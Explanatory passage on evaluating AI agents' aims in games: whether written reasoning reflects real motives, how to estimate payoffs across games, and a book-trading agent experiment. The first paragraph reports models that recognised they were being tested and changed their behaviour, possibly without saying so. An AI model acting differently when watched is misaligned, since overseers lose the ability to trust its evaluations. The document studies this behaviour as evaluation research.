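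An agent's written reasoning can suggest why it made a choice but doesn't prove it. Cobben and colleagues used another model to classify the reasoning behind more than 12,000 decisions. Talk of maximising one's own payoff was 27 percentage points more common when the outcome fell short of the highest total payoff. The agents may have chosen for that reason, or they may have justified their choices afterwards. The same limitation applies to the check for models that recognised they were being tested and changed their behaviour. The researchers found signs of this in the written reasoning of only 0.34 per cent of samples, but they would have missed a model that did it without writing it down.

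For a more demanding check, the designer can estimate the agent's aims from some games and use them to predict its choices in others. In the lookup experiment described earlier, for example, Malenfant varied the payoffs and found the points at which models changed their choices. If one value of w predicts choices in new games, with new labels and stories, the designer can treat it as part of the agent's payoffs and recalculate the equilibria. If the best value changes with the order of the options, the designer hasn't found a stable aim and should limit what the agent may decide.

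An agent acting for a person may also have the wrong payoffs because it knows too little about that person. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees each talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and an agent then traded books for them. When ranking pairs of books, the agents agreed with their owners 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mainly because they knew too little about the people they represented. Better bargaining would have done little to fix that, so a test of such an agent should score its results by the person's own rankings.
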